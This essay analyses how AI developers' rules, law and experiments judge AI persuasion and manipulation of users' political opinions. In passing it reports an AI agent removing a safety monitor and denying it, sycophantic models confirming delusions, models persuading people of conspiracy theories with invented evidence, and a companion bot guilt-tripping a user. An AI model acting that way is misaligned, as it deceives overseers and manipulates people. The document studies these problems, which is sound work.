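Anthropic gives Claude a way to notice when it may be manipulating someone. Claude should treat it as a red flag if it would not be comfortable telling the person how it is influencing them, or if it expects they would be upset to find out.

An assistant can apply the test during a conversation, which it can't do with most of the legal tests. It also doesn't need a theory of manipulation to apply it, because the campaign group's slant, the flattery that keeps a lonely user online and the invented claim about vaccinated neighbours all depend on the other person not being told.

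But passing the test proves little, since the father's open guilt trip would pass it. Anthropic is therefore right to offer the test as a warning sign, not a definition.

Whether a model is comfortable with its own influence depends on its training, and the model that Williams and colleagues trained on users' approval described its harmful advice as harmless. Asking how the *user* would react relies less on the model's view of itself, but honest influence can upset people too. A committed opponent of the tax might resent learning that the assistant began with school funding because most of the money goes there. An assistant that avoided everything a partisan might resent would end up telling each user what they wanted to hear. It would help to ask instead whether the user would have a fair complaint, though this requires some of the judgement the test was meant to avoid.

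### Reliance and contested politics

Anthropic is also concerned about the combined effect of replies that may each be proper. Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude.

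This is a second answer to the problem of scale, and a more practical one for an assistant than OpenAI's red line. Claude can't see the other conversations, but it can consider the effect of giving every user with the same question the same slant, and choose a way of answering that would be acceptable at that scale.

Anthropic's constitution accepts some kinds of reliance. People reasonably trust a doctor or an encyclopedia without checking everything, provided the source is reliable and they would trust it less if it stopped being so. Anthropic judges reliance by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks Claude for working code because he doesn't want to learn programming probably would, while someone who asks it how to vote in every election, and would be embarrassed to admit this, probably wouldn't.

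Anthropic's default for Claude on contested political questions is professional reticence. Claude generally shouldn't volunteer opinions, just as a librarian or a dentist wouldn't usually share their views on abortion at work. The default limits only advocacy, so Claude should still explain a ballot measure, state facts accurately when they are politically sensitive, use neutral terms rather than loaded ones, and give the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks.

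### Neutrality or means

OpenAI's default of objectivity and Anthropic's demand for legitimate means are different kinds of test, although each company uses something of both. The first is about where a reply stands among the competing views, and the second is about how the reply influences its reader. The two tests often give the same result, and the one-sided reply about the tax fails both, but a reply can pass one and fail the other.

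Suppose a user asks whether a measure would double the tax on his house, as a leaflet claims, and the official text shows a rise of 3%. The assistant can legitimately show him the text and tell him the leaflet is wrong, although this favours one side. A rule requiring neutrality would forbid that reply unless it made an exception for established facts. If the assistant instead describes both sides of the measure in equal detail but adds that a clever person like him will surely see which is right, the flattery is manipulative even though the description is balanced.

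Neutrality is also hard to define, since every answer has to include some points and leave out others. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, the assistant should present significant viewpoints fairly and give each attention in proportion to the evidence for it. This is reasonable for a question like how a tax affects employment. If nine out of ten studies find no effect, giving each side one paragraph would mislead the reader.

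When people disagree about values, evidence can't settle how much weight an assistant should give each side. No study shows how much a loss to small firms should count against a gain to schools. The assistant can describe the main positions, but it must still decide how many there are, and its list will reflect what counts as a mainstream view in the country and decade its training text came from. Refusing to answer doesn't avoid the problem, since OpenAI itself says that refusing can also steer people.

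Anthropic meets the same difficulty when it tells Claude to be reticent about contested questions, because somebody has to decide which questions are contested. Whether a vaccine prevents measles is a factual question with a clear answer, even where many people reject that answer, while whether a state should make the vaccine compulsory is a question about liberty and risk. In practice, users ask both questions together.

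The means test comes closer than a neutrality test to identifying what freedom of thought could plausibly forbid. A newspaper columnist argues for one side every week and violates nobody's rights. If neutrality were the legal standard, her column would count as interference with her readers' opinions, and so would every sermon and party broadcast. Neutrality makes more sense as a professional duty, like a judge's or a civil servant's. The duty suits an assistant especially well because so many of the people it answers did not come for an argument. A developer could hold its model to this duty without claiming that every lapse violates human rights.

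### Arguments written to order

Neither company forbids one-sided writing. Under the October 2026 Spec, GPT can take a perspective when a user explicitly asks. Anthropic applies Claude's honesty rules to sincere statements, but not to performances that both parties understand as such. Claude therefore isn't lying when it writes a persuasive essay at a user's request, even if the essay doesn't match its considered view, though it may add a note to that effect.

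This seems right for the person who made the request. If the voter asks for the best arguments in favour of the tax, she knows she will get only one side. She might be preparing for a debate or testing her own opposition. It is harder to know how to respond when the wording is ambiguous. "Why is this tax such a good idea?" could be a request for the supporters' case, or a question from someone who has picked up an assumption and wants to know if it is true. OpenAI's rule against inferring what people want to hear favours a reply that gives the supporters' reasons and mentions that others dispute them. OpenAI had already revised its guidance on such questions in August 2026, when, according to its *Model Release Notes*, it clarified how the assistant should handle false or unsupported premises.

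Suppose the voter posts her commissioned essay through 500 letterboxes. Her neighbours didn't ask for it and may not know that a model wrote it. Anthropic's honesty rules cover only Claude's own sincere assertions. Whether Claude should help someone else persuade or deceive falls under the constitution's principles about harm. OpenAI's 2025 text allows general persuasive political content, such as speeches and debating points, but not content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate their views.

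A line between general and targeted persuasion fits human rights law fairly well. The voter is using her freedom of expression when she distributes an essay, and help with writing it violates her neighbours' rights no more than a speechwriter's help would. Five hundred different letters, each written around one household's fears as inferred from a database, would come much closer to the microtargeting that Khan condemned. But ordinary campaigners also adapt their message to their audience. A candidate who talks about pensions in a retirement home isn't manipulating anybody, so much depends on what "exploit" means.

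### What an operator may change

Operators can have legitimate reasons to want a one-sided assistant. A debating club may want one that argues for whatever motion it is given, and a political party may want one that explains the party's manifesto. Anthropic lets operators turn off Claude's default of giving balanced answers for purposes like debate practice, and OpenAI lets them explicitly request a particular perspective.

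Anthropic does not allow operators to turn Claude against the people it is talking to. Operators may restrict and adjust its behavior, but they may not have it deceive users in damaging ways or manipulate them psychologically against their own interests, for instance through false urgency or threats. The condition "against their own interests" has the same problem as the AI Act's condition of significant harm. The rule against creating false impressions better protects someone like the retired teacher with the slanted news app, because it applies even when there is no damage.

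Suppose the Harbour Party and the campaign group both instruct a model to mention only facts that favour their side. The party's app shows the party's logo on every page, and its users have agreed to hear a party's case. The group's voter guide promises neutrality, which makes it worse on any of the tests so far. However, the model may receive identical instructions in both cases and no information about the web page around the conversation.

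A developer could solve this by making the model label the perspective in its reply, for example with "Here is the case for the measure." The label wouldn't hurt the party, whose users expect advocacy, but it would reveal that the voter guide isn't neutral. The model could follow the rule without knowing anything about the web page, and the disclosure test would apply to operators as well as to the model. Labeling a perspective is also simpler than judging an operator's motives. Some operators would object that a fixed label spoils their product. That objection is reasonable for a novelist's villain or a practice opponent in a debate, but in those cases the setting usually makes it obvious that the model is performing.

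### Good ends

The absolute protection of thought means that a good purpose can't excuse an interference. The two companies come near that position by different routes.

Anthropic restricts the methods Claude may use to influence people. Claude shouldn't tell even white lies, such as praising a disappointing present. Honesty isn't among the constitution's few absolute constraints, but Anthropic wants it to work almost like one. Claude would therefore refuse if a health ministry asked it to tell parents, falsely, that every other family on their street had vaccinated its children, however many lives the lie might save. It could tell them truthfully how dangerous measles is and vividly describe a real outbreak, because that appeal to fear would be accurate and relevant.

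OpenAI mainly restricts the ends that a model may pursue. It says that benefiting humanity is "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". A model that isn't supposed to act on its own idea of the public good shouldn't mislead a voter to help schools. On paper, OpenAI applies a similar restraint to its own interests, since it wants responses to benefit the user rather than its revenue.

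Restricting a model's own goals does not restrict an operator's. The health ministry has a good goal of its own and can instruct the model to pursue it, and the model's restraint in pursuing the public good on its own initiative gives it no reason to refuse. Any limit must then come from rules about honesty and manipulation. For influence on opinion, Anthropic's approach is therefore closer to the absolute right, because a rule about means applies regardless of who chooses the goal.

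A company's near-absolute rule is still less secure than a treaty. OpenAI has revised the Spec seven times since May 2024 without needing outside approval. Revision can improve the rules, as the change to "Don't try to change anyone's mind" shows, but it can also quickly remove protections that users depend on.

### Whether models follow the documents

These rules describe intended behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that their models may fall short of it. ChatGPT did in April 2025, when an update made it sycophantic. More recently, Constantin notes, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

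*SpecEval* (2025) was an early attempt to measure, from outside, the gap between developers' rules and their models' behaviour. It breaks a developer's document into separate statements about behaviour. A language model then writes prompts to test each statement, adapting them as it goes, and language models judge whether the replies comply. In one example, GPT-4.1 broke a rule about being "rationally optimistic" by giving a user unrealistic guarantees, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered balanced encouragement. The audit covered 16 models from six developers and more than 100 statements, and found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent across providers.

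The audit tests whether a developer's model satisfies the developer's own document, according to the developer's own judging model. This modest standard is part of the audit's appeal, because a company can hardly call it unfair. But a judge trained on the same material as the model may share its blind spots. If that material presents one view of taxation as common sense, the judge will rate a reply built on that view as perfectly objective. The models in the audit are also old by now, so its figures are weak evidence about current assistants.

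*SpecEval* checks many kinds of behaviour, while OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* focuses on objectivity. OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with slants from across the political spectrum, and scored the replies along five axes. Its models were nearly objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on challenging, emotionally charged ones. When bias appeared, the model usually expressed a personal opinion, covered one side more fully, or escalated the user's charged language.

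That pattern matters because users are most likely to want agreement on charged questions. Someone who calmly asks what a tax would do gets a fair answer, while someone who is furious about it gets a slanted one. The finding is also more useful than a single score because it identifies particular faults that a developer can train against. However, OpenAI wrote the test, trained the models and decided what an objective answer looks like, so a good result would not reassure a critic who thinks its idea of the political centre is off.

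Tests that score one reply at a time will also miss a slight slant that shows up only across several hundred replies. Testing a model without an operator's instructions doesn't detect what operators do with it. An auditor could give models the campaign group's secret instruction, have simulated voters ask for neutral information, and count how often the replies conceal the slant. This would show whether the limits on operators hold when users need them most.

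## What experiments show about how AI changes opinions

An auditor can detect slant by reading a model's replies, but needs human participants to measure how it changes opinions. In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rate the statement again. Researchers randomly assign other participants to a conversation about something unrelated. The difference between the groups' final ratings is the effect of the persuasive conversation.

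A change in people's opinions after they talk with a model doesn't show that the model manipulated them, since a good teacher would change opinions too. An experiment helps to separate persuasion from interference only if it also varies or records something besides opinion change, such as the accuracy of the model's claims or what participants know about its aim.

### Facts and accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested what makes a model persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about political issues, covering 707 issues in total. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9 points relative to a control group. A month after one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

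The researchers also varied the models' instructions. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, was less persuasive than the instruction simply to persuade. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

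The settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than not. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions stressed information. In the most persuasive combinations of settings, models made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of those were inaccurate.

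The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. Still, rational persuasion requires evidence that the listener can assess, and hardly anyone can assess 22 claims in a few minutes. The experiment can't show how many participants weighed the evidence and how many were only impressed by the amount of it.

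Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates in real election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. The conversations shifted preferences by more than video advertisements typically do. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*, puts the American shift at nearly four points after about six minutes of conversation. The experiments also covered a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, and roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to a summary of the paper.

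Participants in these experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so its influence did not depend on hiding that aim. However, the AI's accuracy was uneven. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when explicitly told to be truthful. A developer who gives a model that instruction therefore can't assume that it will be equally accurate for every party.

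### True and false conclusions by the same method

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect lasted for weeks. Many people welcomed this as a good use of persuasive AI. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues then tested whether such conversations could also increase belief in conspiracy theories, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026).

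The researchers recruited 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The model then argued for or against it. Over 90% of the theories the researchers checked in the first three studies were false. The table gives the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

| Model and instructions | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
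| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to invent evidence | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, allowed to invent evidence | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4, allowed to invent evidence | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the studies in the first two rows, the model misled people about as effectively as it corrected them. The size of a shift in opinion therefore doesn't show whether the influence was legitimate. Participants' impressions were no better a guide, since they rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger than the correcting model's and considered the two about equally unbiased.

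The instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the misleading effect by roughly two-thirds. In about 15% of the conversations, the model made no real attempt to promote the theory and often ended up arguing against it. But when it did promote the theory, it had 64% of the standard model's effect while using mostly true statements. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or misleading people with selected truths. The one-sided reply about the tax misleads in the same way, so a test of accuracy has to cover the overall impression too, as Anthropic's honesty rule does.

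The same instruction did not make the model significantly less persuasive when it argued *against* conspiracy theories. When GPT-4o had no safeguards, almost 12% of its claims against the theories were false, although its conclusions were usually right. Some people claim that a good cause can justify dishonest methods, but in this experiment the model was about as persuasive for the good cause when it was honest. A health ministry might also lose little persuasive power by dropping its invented claim about the neighbours.

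When instructed to promote the theories, another model, GPT-5.2, argued against them in 62.5% of conversations, and average belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build models that resist such instructions, though models from the other three companies in that study usually complied.

After a second conversation in which GPT-4o rebutted its own false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start. But everyone who had been misled received this correction immediately, while a voter who reads a slanted guide gets no such follow-up. The participants also started out undecided, so the results may not apply to people with firm views.

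### Personal data

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed to confirm the common assumption that microtargeting, which Khan condemned, works unusually well. In the study, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

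When GPT-4 had this personal data, participants' odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view were 81% higher than in ordinary debates between two people. That figure combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of the data. Measuring the effect of the data alone requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original paper reported a significant difference between the two, but *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew that result because of a calculation error. The best estimate is still that the data helped, but the study was too small to rule out that it made no difference.

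Larger experiments suggest the gain from tailoring arguments is small. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring, using participants' initial views and, in some cases, demographic and political details. On average, tailoring added 0.4 points to the persuasive effect. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

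Some earlier evidence points the other way. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) reports an experiment in which people rated AI-written messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their political ideology, and were willing to donate more to politicians who used them. But people can rate a message as persuasive because they already agree with it, so those ratings are weaker evidence than a measured change in opinion.

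On present evidence, the persuasive power of personal data is a poor reason to treat microtargeting as interference. Privacy and consent are better reasons, and they don't depend on whether the technique works. Whether personal data makes assistants more persuasive also remains open, because the models in Salvi's and Hackenburg's studies used short questionnaires, while an assistant with a memory may have access to more intimate details, such as a user losing sleep over his rent.

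### Writing assistants and unnoticed influence

Writing assistants are a good way to study concealment, one of Shaheed's four factors, because a user who accepts a suggested phrase may not feel that anyone is arguing with her. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that favoured one answer, and it influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

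In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea with 2,582 people, on topics that included the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Participants' opinions again moved towards the assistant's position, and most didn't notice that its suggestions were biased. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that opinions shifted by about half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who rejected the suggested text, and that warnings about bias made little difference.

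*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation, describing how people who write with an AI stop searching their memories for ideas and start judging and developing the ones on the screen. This complicates Bublitz's suggestion that people have more control over a change when they take an active part in it, because these writers were active throughout but the assistant's suggestions determined what they thought about.

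Writing assistants also change the opinions people express, which belong to the outer forum. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, collected political paragraphs from 2,939 writers and showed them to 11,091 readers. Readers saw writers as more opinionated when the writers had used AI. The writers objected to many such distortions, but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them. Perhaps they valued good prose more than an exact statement of their views, and they are entitled to make that choice.

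### What disclosure changes

Since 2 August 2026, article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether a notice saying so protects people from persuasion. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose about as much with a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated (13.1 points) as without one (12.6 points). Nearly everyone in both groups already knew that they were talking to an AI.

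A third group also saw the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Support rose by only 6.3 points in that group. The result supports disclosing partisan instructions, which a law could require the news app's owner to do. It may overstate the effect of a simple label such as "Here is the case for the measure", because participants also learned that the campaign wanted to hide its aim, which alone could make them suspicious. The study covered a single conversation, and people may start to ignore such notices once they see them every day.

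Other warnings have had less effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a sycophantic model. Those who read a warning about sycophancy considered the model less objective, but the warning had little effect on how much the model's advice swayed them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 participants, in which chatbots steered shoppers towards sponsored products. "Sponsored" labels did not make the steering clear to the shoppers, and most kept the book they had chosen even after the researchers fully explained the experiment.

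These results count against treating a disclosure notice as a complete defence. They don't show that disclosure is useless, though, because part of the remaining effect may be legitimate. Someone who knows that a chatbot is campaigning for a policy and still finds its evidence convincing has arguably been persuaded in the ordinary way.

### Eight weeks of hidden steering

In most of these experiments, researchers choose a topic and pay people to discuss it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use it for whatever they liked. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally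 into a conversation.

After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point of support in an imagined vote. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's opinions differ.) Velez and colleagues can't rule out that the true effect on votes was zero. In a separate group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. The gap seems to be mainly due to a lack of opportunity, since the subject never came up for 40% of the people in the secret group, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it.

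The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, whereas some of the secret arguments were made weeks before the final survey. More importantly, the result applies to a chatbot that has to wait for an opening, and our voter provides one by asking about the ballot measure.

A smaller test within the same project is closer to her case. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had told either to be balanced or to present a more positive view. The positive version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.10 three weeks later. This suggests that a slanted answer to a question can have a modest effect that lasts for weeks, even if a hidden campaign in unrelated conversations achieves little.

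### Counting manipulative techniques

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured manipulation more directly. Their team at Google DeepMind defines it as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. This is close to the account on which manipulation bypasses or subverts reason. To make it countable, they chose eight techniques:

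- appeals to guilt;
- appeals to fear;
- maligning other people or groups;
- making someone doubt their surroundings;
- making someone doubt their own perception;
- false promises;
- pressure to conform;
- false urgency or scarcity.

The experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who made decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements. One group talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to use manipulative techniques. A second group talked to the same model when it had a hidden goal and orders not to deceive, but no instructions to use those techniques. The third group read one-sided information cards. In the policy conversations, an AI judge found at least one of the techniques in 30.3% of the model's replies to the first group and 8.8% to the second.

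More manipulation did not reliably mean more influence. On public policy, both versions of the model changed people's beliefs more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. Beliefs tended to change less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned other people. These are only correlations; the model may, for example, have turned to guilt when a participant was already resisting.

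The researchers count manipulative techniques separately from changes in opinion. This distinction matters in law because a court that required proof of a changed opinion would excuse much clumsy manipulation, while a court that inferred manipulation from a changed opinion would condemn honest argument.

However, none of the eight techniques on their list covers leaving out relevant facts. The one-sided reply about the tax would be scored as using none of them, and the comparison cards were selective too. The evaluation therefore can't show how selection alone affects people's opinions.

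The researchers also measured behaviour, such as willingness to sign a petition or give up part of a bonus payment. This is relevant to article 5 of the AI Act. On policy, people who talked to either version of the model were more willing to sign a petition than those who read the cards. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on political behaviour. The results differed between countries and subjects, so a developer that has tested a model on investments in Britain can't assume it knows how the model affects voters in India.

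Some researchers save money by using software in place of human participants. *CogManip* (2026) uses GPT-4o both to simulate the user and to rate how manipulative 13 other models are. Such a test can show what a model writes, but the simulated user has no real opinion that could change. Akbulut and colleagues found higher rates of manipulative techniques in simulated conversations than in real ones, so these scores may not apply to conversations with real people.

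### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her values, or her actions don't fit those values. Because a conversation rarely reveals someone's values, the researchers mainly counted the *potential* for disempowerment, and had a model grade each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe".

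Confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counts as severe potential for distorting reality. Giving biased information counts as moderate, which might cover the one-sided reply about the tax. Handing moral decisions to the assistant counts as potential for distorting value judgements, even if its advice is good. The measure is therefore better for finding risky conversations than for finding rights violations.

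About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. The model usually did this by agreeing with what users already believed, and seldom by inventing facts. In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. The real number may be higher, because people who act on bad advice don't always come back to say so.

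These figures are rough. The grading model came within one level of human graders more than 95% of the time, but that standard is easy to meet on a four-level scale. Because the cases are so rare, misgrading a few conversations in every thousand could change the rate a great deal.

In a separate sample of rated conversations, users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and also to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an influence was legitimate, and training a model on it is risky.

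### Measuring each criterion

A reviewer can check some criteria from a conversation's transcript alone, because it shows what the user asked for and whether the assistant threatened her, flattered her or urged her to hurry. Most of DeepMind's eight techniques can be identified this way, though the reviewer may need other information to interpret them, such as whether a feared danger is real.

Other criteria always require facts from outside the conversation. Hackenburg's and Costello's teams needed web searches to judge accuracy. Someone who reads only the three true sentences about the tax can't know that an official estimate is missing. The operator's secret instructions don't appear in the user's transcript either, although seeing such instructions halved the effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The user's values are the hardest to find out, which is why Sharma and colleagues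 settled for measuring potential.

A slight slant and worse treatment of gullible users become visible only across many conversations. The effect on opinion is also visible only across many people, because an experiment compares the averages of groups. Even in a perfect experiment, nobody can tell whether a particular participant changed her mind because of the model or would have done so anyway. This supports Teo's view that a complainant shouldn't have to prove that an influence worked on her. It also makes the AI Act's condition about decisions people would not otherwise have made much easier to test for a group than for one voter.

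A regulator could run such a test on the partisan voter guide by giving half the volunteers the guide's answers and the other half balanced ones, then comparing their opinions a month later. The result would show how much the slant changes opinions. To decide whether the slant is illegitimate, the regulator would still have to read the guide's instructions and find out which facts the guide leaves out.

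## Seven cases judged by all three sets of criteria

This section applies the legal tests, the philosophical accounts and the developers' rules to seven invented cases to show where they agree and disagree. Unless noted, the user is an adult and no operator has given the assistant special instructions. The legal verdicts treat each assistant as if a state ran it, because the absolute right binds only states directly.

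Several of the developers' verdicts rely on worked examples that OpenAI published in October 2025. The company replaced that text a year later, but Mowshowitz compared the versions and considers them "philosophically and practically similar".

### 1. True but one-sided facts

In this case, the voter who asked what the tax measure would do gets three true facts in favour of it. The reply leaves out the economists who oppose the measure and the official estimate about small firms.

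The case is clearest under the developers' criteria. OpenAI treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as "lying by omission". It also published a model answer to a similar question, whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. That answer gives the arguments about revenue and fairness, then the risks that investment will fall and capital will leave the country. The voter's reply resembles only the first half of that answer.

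The legal verdict is much less certain. Shaheed reports an allegation that technology companies distort the information people see by selectively displaying or omitting it, in ways that "might manipulate thought". This does not imply that every omission is a violation, and one reply that the voter can easily check probably falls below any threshold of seriousness.

Philosophers would want to know, for example, whether somebody left out the estimate while believing it was relevant, or had an aim that the voter couldn't see, but the reply doesn't show either. A developer can skip these questions, because it can call the reply poor work and retrain the model without accusing anyone.

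### 2. "Change my mind"

A user writes that he opposes rent control and adds, "Change my mind." The assistant gives him the strongest case for rent control and doesn't mention the objections.

OpenAI published an almost identical case, in which the user writes, "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." The approved reply argues that taxes pay for essential services. OpenAI rejects a reply that tells the user he is entitled to his opinion, though it recommended roughly that reply for a flat-earther in 2024. The newer verdict is consistent with the law, because the Covenant's drafters did not count moral and intellectual persuasion as coercion, and this user has consented about as clearly as anyone can.

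Most philosophers would call the reply rational persuasion, provided the arguments are honest. It might count as manipulation under Gorin's suggestion that manipulation deliberately fails to track reasons, because the assistant would have argued the opposite just as hard if the user had asked. A barrister or a debating coach would do the same. The fault seems to lie in the definition, since the user knows he is hearing one side and can allow for it.

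He agreed to hear one side, but not to be given an invented study. His consent also doesn't automatically extend to later requests. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, a German article on the October 2026 revision, reports that a model should not turn a request made in one context into a lasting preference unless the user says so. If he asks next month how rent control has worked in Berlin, he should get a balanced answer.

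### 3. A correction nobody asked for

A man wants help with a letter to his council objecting to the height of a planned phone mast. He says in passing that 5G spreads viruses. The assistant writes the letter and adds two sentences explaining that radio waves can't carry a virus.

The law permits this. According to Shaheed, the drafters of the Universal Declaration did not regard ordinary social influences such as persuasion as impermissible. No philosophical account rules it out either, because the assistant openly gives the man a true reason that he can check.

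OpenAI is more cautious than the law. In the 2025 text, it lets the assistant explain that a theory has no factual support but does not want it to "try to persuade the user". The two sentences meet this standard, but raising viruses again in every later message would not, although a neighbour would have the right to do so. It is unclear where explaining ends and persuading begins, especially as the same text says the assistant should be a "firm sounding board" that will challenge a user's thinking. The restraint also has a drawback, because experiments have found that conversations with an AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories.

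Anthropic's position is similar. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues) says Claude should be honest with people even when they would rather not hear the truth, but it also lists unrequested moralising among the habits that make an assistant annoying and less useful. A short factual correction is honest without moralising.

The man should get his letter whether or not he accepts the correction. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but the user decides whether to send it. If the assistant withheld the letter until the man gave up his theory, it would be pressuring him, and the accuracy of the correction would not justify that.

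### 4. Advice built on a remembered fear

In March a woman tells her assistant that she dreads going blind, as her father did. In October she asks whether slightly raised blood sugar matters. The assistant replies, accurately, that diabetes can destroy eyesight and that exercise lowers the risk. It mentions eyesight first because of what she said in March, but doesn't mention that conversation.

The hidden-influence account counts against this reply because she doesn't know why it begins where it does. The reply is acceptable on Noggle's account if the fear is proportionate to the danger. The legal verdict depends on what a reasonable user would expect an assistant with a memory to do. Both developers would probably allow the reply under certain conditions, which are easier to meet with disclosure.

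### 5. Guilt at bedtime

A 34-year-old man says goodnight to the companion bot he subscribes to. The bot replies that it will just wait in the dark until he comes back. He stays for another twenty minutes, and something similar happens most nights.

Under the pressure account, this is clearly manipulation, and both developers have rules against it, but a court would probably not find that the bot had interfered with his freedom of thought. How much these judgments differ depends partly on his age.

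### 6. Suggestions that lean one way

A student is writing an essay on whether to lower the voting age to 16. Her AI writing assistant keeps finishing her sentences with points in favour, such as the taxes that working teenagers pay, and rarely offers a point against. She accepts about a third of the suggestions and never notices the pattern, which the company that makes the assistant did not plan.

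Experiments have found that biased suggestions can shift writers' opinions, mostly without their noticing. The closest parallel in the human rights literature is search rankings. Shaheed cites five experiments in the United States and India in which rankings shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. One reason is that many people choose and trust the results near the top. A suggested phrase has a similar advantage over the ideas the student would have had to think of herself.

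Even so, the legal factor of concealment and the trickery account fit this case badly, because nobody intended the influence. Klenk's account depends on how the company chose the suggestions. If training favoured phrases simply because writers tend to accept them, the company chose them without regard to whether they give the student any reason to change her view.

The developers' rules also don't fit this case neatly. The tool has no agenda of its own, so OpenAI's ban on steering doesn't clearly apply, and Anthropic's honesty rules don't clearly cover sentences that become the student's once she accepts them. Both companies wrote their rules mainly for an assistant that talks to the user, but this one writes in her voice.

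A single suggestion cannot be balanced, because it has to end the sentence one way or the other. But a developer can give the tool a few thousand half-written sentences and check whether it completes arguments against the change as readily as arguments for it. The developer could also have the tool offer two endings that favor different positions, although some writers would find that irritating.

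### 7. A small lean, many times over

Before a referendum on a proposed carbon tax, five million people ask a model about it. The model starts with the cost to drivers in 55% of its answers and with the climate benefits in the other 45%. Every answer covers both sides fairly.

No reader has much to complain about. But if the lean changes the vote of one reader in a thousand, it changes 5,000 votes. The legal thresholds and most philosophical accounts barely apply to this case, because they concern the effect on each person separately.

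### The verdicts side by side

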